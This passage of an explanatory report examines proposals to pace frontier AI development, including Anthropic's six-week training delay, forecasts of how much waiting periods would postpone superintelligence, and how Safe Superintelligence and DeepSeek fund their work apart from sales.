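- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait.
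- The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities had outrun its safety and security.

Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become.

### What Anthropic did alone

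*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes several steps, including Anthropic's six-week delay, which moves the start of pretraining from November to January. Anthropic will extend the delay if its work on security and alignment is not far enough along. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters meant to stop people using a model for things like cyberattacks. This has delayed some launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of its most senior capabilities leaders.

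The release pause probably costs Anthropic the most money now, because a finished model earns less while customers can't buy it. But it does little to slow the use of AI to build better AI, since the company can still use the model internally. The 14-day wait does slow that work and costs Anthropic almost nothing in current sales, but it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

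### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which reports the estimate, adds that the group's model probably understates the effect slightly.

The number is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods with existing models during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, they can use what they have learned since November, so the delayed model may be better than one started in November would have been.

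The delay deprives Anthropic of six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that help would make research 6% faster, Anthropic loses about two and a half days of progress (42 days × 0.06). If it would make research 50% faster, the loss is 21 days. A delay of the same length would therefore matter more later, once AI does more of the work.

A waiting period also has more effect because it applies to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The other figures below are Lifland's medians.

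| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
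| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

These forecasts all depend on one model of how AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, even a legally required 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

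Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since if a rival is three months behind, Anthropic could lose half its lead by starting six weeks late without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous model.

The estimate of two to three days is a good reason to doubt that the delay slows the industry, but it is weak evidence about how safe the next model will be. Anthropic says it will use the six weeks to protect that model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Either could make the model safer even if it arrives almost on schedule.

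### Signal, gesture or capture

One reading of the delay is that Anthropic is showing rivals and governments that it is serious about slowing down. A promise to slow down is easy to make, so competitors have little reason to believe it until the company gives something up. Amodei also thinks good practices spread through the job market. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices led them to join, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Lifland sees some value in Anthropic gaining experience with a waiting period.

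The delay sets Anthropic back, but it is hard to measure by how much, because the company has not published how much revenue or how large a lead it expects to lose. Anthropic could afford the delay unusually well, because it had just completed an initial share sale that Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, calls the largest on record. And if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, the company could stop for six weeks and still make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at last year's pace.

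Others see little more than a gesture. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the wider strategy of staying in front to spread good practices, arguing that it also makes everyone else go faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension in his essay.

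David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or trying to shape the rules in its own favour. The charge has some basis in the case of the November plan, because a company with Anthropic's revenue can pay for testing, risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small one can. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

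But a company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for a single national rule and protection from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. The waiting period could also hurt the leading company most, because a follower whose new model only matched those already in use might not have to wait. On the evidence so far, the plan looks more like a sincere proposal that Anthropic can easily accept than a scheme to shut out competitors.

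January should provide better evidence. If Anthropic extends the delay while a rival is selling a better model, few people will dismiss the delay as a gesture. If it starts training on time, outsiders will need to know what it set out to fix and whether the evaluators agree that it succeeded. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January. A longer waiting period in that framework would be stronger evidence than another essay.

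The charge of regulatory capture will be easier to judge once Congress has a draft bill. It would be more credible if Anthropic's lobbyists tried to weaken the clauses on liability and state law or opposed lighter requirements for small companies, and less credible if Anthropic still backed the waiting period after falling behind its competitors.

### Why nobody slows down alone

The signatories of the July letter wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Constantin reports that, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in Gemini's abilities to self-improvement.

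As in the race model, each company may prefer a joint slowdown to a race and still prefer racing to falling behind. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days before using each new model for research, a rival three months behind might catch up, whereas the gap would stay about the same if both waited. Each company therefore needs some assurance that the others are waiting too. They can't easily arrange this among themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination need government support.

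The same problem exists between countries. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international deal. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the US alone would still slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

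### What inspectors would have to check

Lifland favours a cap on the computing that companies use for AI research, partly because he distrusts rules that depend on proving a model safe. Computing is probably the easiest thing to measure, since inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters. But the same chip can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon, so inspectors would also need reliable records of what each job was for.

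Whoever enforced a waiting period would have to know when a model finished training and which models the researchers used afterwards. They would also have to check whether a company was training its next model on text or code that the restricted model had written. A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" better than the last. In estimating a two-month delay, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every upgrade.

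Deciding whether to block a model is harder, because someone has to judge whether its safeguards have kept up with its abilities. Anthropic gave different answers about its own research threshold on consecutive days in November, one for a released model and one for its future progress. Both answers may have been right, but a joint agreement would have to specify which one counts. Lifland expects the decisions to be disputed however the agreement is worded, but would still rather the government made them than the companies.

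Embedded evaluators could do much of this checking, and METR's 11 weeks of work at Anthropic suggest that such access is practical. Without them, the public depends on company reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about these reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic invited METR in, but a joint slowdown would require the same access at every frontier company, including any that would rather keep evaluators out, and some comparable way of checking laboratories in China.

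## Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek: pursuing the goal without relying on sales

Two labs have tried to escape the pressure of sales in different ways. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), an American startup, is funded by investors and still had no revenue in July 2026, so it had no customers to lose by delaying a product. DeepSeek, from the Chinese city of Hangzhou, began with a hedge fund's profits. It sells access to its models, but its founder treats sales as a sideline.

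### One goal and one product

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. His co-founders were Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. In its founding statement, SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and said its business model would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Although SSI chose not to rely on sales, it still planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

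Hetzner (2024) pointed out that SSI's founders had not said how they would cover their costs and earn investors a return, or whether they would cap profits as OpenAI then did. Even patient investors expect a return, so it was fair for one reader in *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, to ask whether the founders objected only to short-term pressure and intended to "profit immensely from AGI".

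The figures below come mainly from IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) and 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), two Chinese summaries of Western press reports.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and others |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks, Alphabet, Nvidia and others |
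| July 2026 | Reportedly $5 billion | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

The data company PitchBook counts $7 billion raised before the July deal, so about $4 billion is missing from this list.

SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months while it had nothing to sell. If investors in 2025 gave it a 10% chance of success and expected it to be worth nothing otherwise, a successful SSI would have to be worth $320 billion for them to break even on average. At a 5% chance, it would have to be worth $640 billion. These investors don't need SSI to release a new model every few months, but they need an enormous eventual payoff and have to keep believing it will come.

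Nvidia invested in SSI after getting rare access to its confidential work, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. Sutskever said SSI had research worth scaling up and needed a big Nvidia computer to do it. SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

SSI had relied mostly on chips from Google, whose parent company is also an investor. SSI will now help Nvidia develop its computing platforms, so Nvidia can gain from the deal even if SSI never releases anything. But Nvidia makes its money by selling chips, so it has little reason to want SSI to slow down and use fewer of them.

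### What waiting costs a company with no sales

In the earlier example of a 60-day delay, a firm lost $3 billion in business by waiting. SSI would lose no sales, but it would still pay 60 days of salaries and computing costs. SSI is worth much less than that firm, though, so it has less to lose in an accident. If the delay cut the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, as in that example, it would be worth $160 million to a company valued at $32 billion (0.005 × $32 billion).

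On purely financial grounds, SSI would wait only if its running costs were below $160 million for 60 days, or about $1 billion a year. SSI doesn't publish its costs, but a tenfold increase in computing could easily push them above that. Having no customers makes waiting cheaper but doesn't guarantee that a company will wait. SSI would still have to worry about a rival reaching superintelligence first.

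### Second thoughts about secrecy

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and ahead of time. He argued that showing people powerful AI helps because they find it hard to imagine. He still saw merit in staying out of the market's "rat race", but said the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change.

It is unclear how far the plan has changed. In July 2026, 余 still wrote that SSI intended to release no intermediate products. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a product might be close. According to the newspaper's Hebrew edition, SSI intends the product to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time.

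That sounds more like a useful assistant than a finished superintelligence. Releasing it would fit Sutskever's newer view, but it would also give SSI customers, which the company had set out to do without. Once people depended on the product, they would want it to work reliably and keep improving.

### DeepSeek's patron

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also built High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's early research. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said DeepSeek's ultimate goal was AGI and that it had no plans to raise money soon. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, adding that the problem was the American ban on selling advanced chips to China.

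DeepSeek's chief executive was also its patron, so the company avoided the trouble OpenAI had in 2017, when Elon Musk, OpenAI's patron, threatened to stop paying during a fight over control. The arrangement gave researchers freedom but made the company dependent on one man's fortune and judgment.

A company free of commercial pressure does not necessarily use that freedom to be careful. Liang's goal differs from Sutskever's. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions neither safety nor what is at stake for humanity, only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the dangers of AGI never came up in a meeting of almost four hours with investors in May 2026.

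A transcript of this meeting leaked in July. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine. DeepSeek and Liang have not confirmed it, and Huxiu warns that software produced the text from a recording, so some names and numbers may be wrong.

### Low prices and open models

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can run them without paying the company. It also sells access to the models on its own servers. In May 2024 its V2 model cost 1 yuan per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo.

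By 2026 Liang's pricing rule was that a batch of servers should earn back its purchase price in about ten months. A server that costs 100,000 yuan would have to clear 10,000 yuan a month. Over five years it would bring in 600,000 yuan, six times its price, which is probably where Liang's figure of a sixfold profit comes from.

Liang told investors that DeepSeek could charge twice as much and customers would use nearly as many tokens. If he is right, the company gives up almost as much revenue as it collects. He said staff cheered in the company's group chat when he cut one model's price to a quarter of what it had been.

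Releasing its models openly also gives DeepSeek a commercial reason to keep its prices low. Other firms can run the same models and sell access, but Liang says their costs are higher, so they can't make money at DeepSeek's price. If DeepSeek aimed for a hundredfold profit, a firm with 20 times its costs could still undercut it.

Pressure from customers does seem weaker at DeepSeek. Liang said assigned projects should take up no more than half a researcher's time, and that staff seldom work overtime. When millions of people began using DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025, the company made little effort to keep them or earn money from them. Liang compared such opportunities to sesame seeds, and the larger ones further ahead to watermelons.

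### From one patron to many investors

In June 2026, two years after Liang said he had no plans to raise money, DeepSeek's first outside round brought in about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, more than anyone else. A second round in the autumn had a reported size of 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

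DeepSeek raised money partly for computing power and partly to keep its staff. By Liang's account, it had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American labs had. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026) reports that Liang called a stable team the one interest he could not give up, and that employees received share options after the first round. Options make people less likely to leave, but they also give them a stake in the company's price, which can matter a great deal, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023.

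DeepSeek invited only a few institutions to its first funding round and put many restrictions on them. One investor told 刘 that his institution turned down the deal because DeepSeek revealed too little about how it would make money or how shareholders could eventually sell their shares. DeepSeek promised prospective investors that it would put breakthrough research first, keep releasing its models openly and not hurry to make money, according to 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*.

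Those who did invest still asked Liang how he would balance AGI research against the stock market. "We want it all," he replied, according to The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. He said DeepSeek could have a lofty mission, but "at bottom we are a company". He hoped for a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers in 2026, and said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could focus entirely on selling access to its models.

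If DeepSeek's annual revenue were $500 million, its November valuation would be about 180 times its sales. Anthropic's offer price that month was about 22 times its annual sales at the third-quarter rate. DeepSeek's shareholders are therefore relying much more on future growth, and Yicai Global reports that investors now want to know whether the company can produce commercial results that justify its valuation. DeepSeek had planned to list in Shanghai in 2027, but ChinaTalk reports that Liang was so angry about the leak that he postponed the listing again.

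### The state as an investor

Liang told investors that the Chinese government "won't give me a single cent". He was making a point about having to survive as a business, and the state did invest. A national AI fund put almost 1 billion yuan into the first round. In the second, the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile supplied roughly 8 billion yuan, about 7.7% of the money. China Telecom, also state-owned, invested too. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* counts some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the backers.

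There is no public evidence that these shareholders have changed what DeepSeek studies or releases. But national goals already affect its spending. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its AI chips, and that Liang said he was buying them mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, which an ordinary customer would not have asked him to do. The state can also influence a Chinese company without owning shares, so its power over DeepSeek predates these investments.

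### What each company gave up

| | SSI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from users | None from the public by July 2026 | Plenty, but Liang gives much of it low priority |
| Revenue for computing | None by July 2026 | Perhaps a few hundred million dollars in 2026 |
| Outside scrutiny | Nvidia has seen some of the research, but the public hasn't | Anyone can test the released models, but the company says little about itself |
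| Remaining sources of pressure | Investors and chip suppliers | Liang, other investors, staff with options and the state |

Liang told investors that models' tendency to make things up was solvable but "isn't a priority", because he saw it as a product problem. A company that relied on sales would have more reason to fix it. SSI has even less chance than DeepSeek to learn from users' complaints.

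Open models give outsiders much more to examine. Liang said the models DeepSeek publishes are identical to those it runs itself, so researchers can test them without asking permission. But they can't test models DeepSeek hasn't released. Liang wants each new model to help build the next one, and said its first purpose is to be useful to DeepSeek. A model could therefore develop a dangerous ability inside the company before outsiders could test it.

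### Does secrecy help?

When a company develops AI in private, society gets no practice with it. If SSI had followed its original plan to the end, its first public system would have been a superintelligence. Schools, hospitals and courts would have had no weaker version to learn from, and governments would have been writing rules for something only a few dozen people had used.

Other companies' products give people some of that practice, so it matters less that one lab releases nothing, as long as its rivals keep releasing models. But Sutskever is looking for a method quite different from today's language models. If he finds one, years of experience with chatbots may be a poor guide to what it can do.

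The case for secrecy is that releases speed up the race. Within five days of the release of DeepSeek's cheap V2 model, Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, cut the price of an entry-level model, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang said he had not meant to start a price war. Publishing a model's design also saves competitors months of work, and DeepSeek cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

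In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the risk is also usually lower when rivals don't know each other's capabilities. But SSI has not kept its work completely secret. Rivals know that Nvidia looked at its research and then reportedly paid $5 billion for a stake. They don't know how close SSI is to its goal, and they may assume it is very close.

A lab can also warn society without selling anything or publishing its methods, by letting a government safety institute test its models in private and report on the models' capabilities. SSI has already shown its research to a chip supplier, so showing its models to government testers would not require much more trust.
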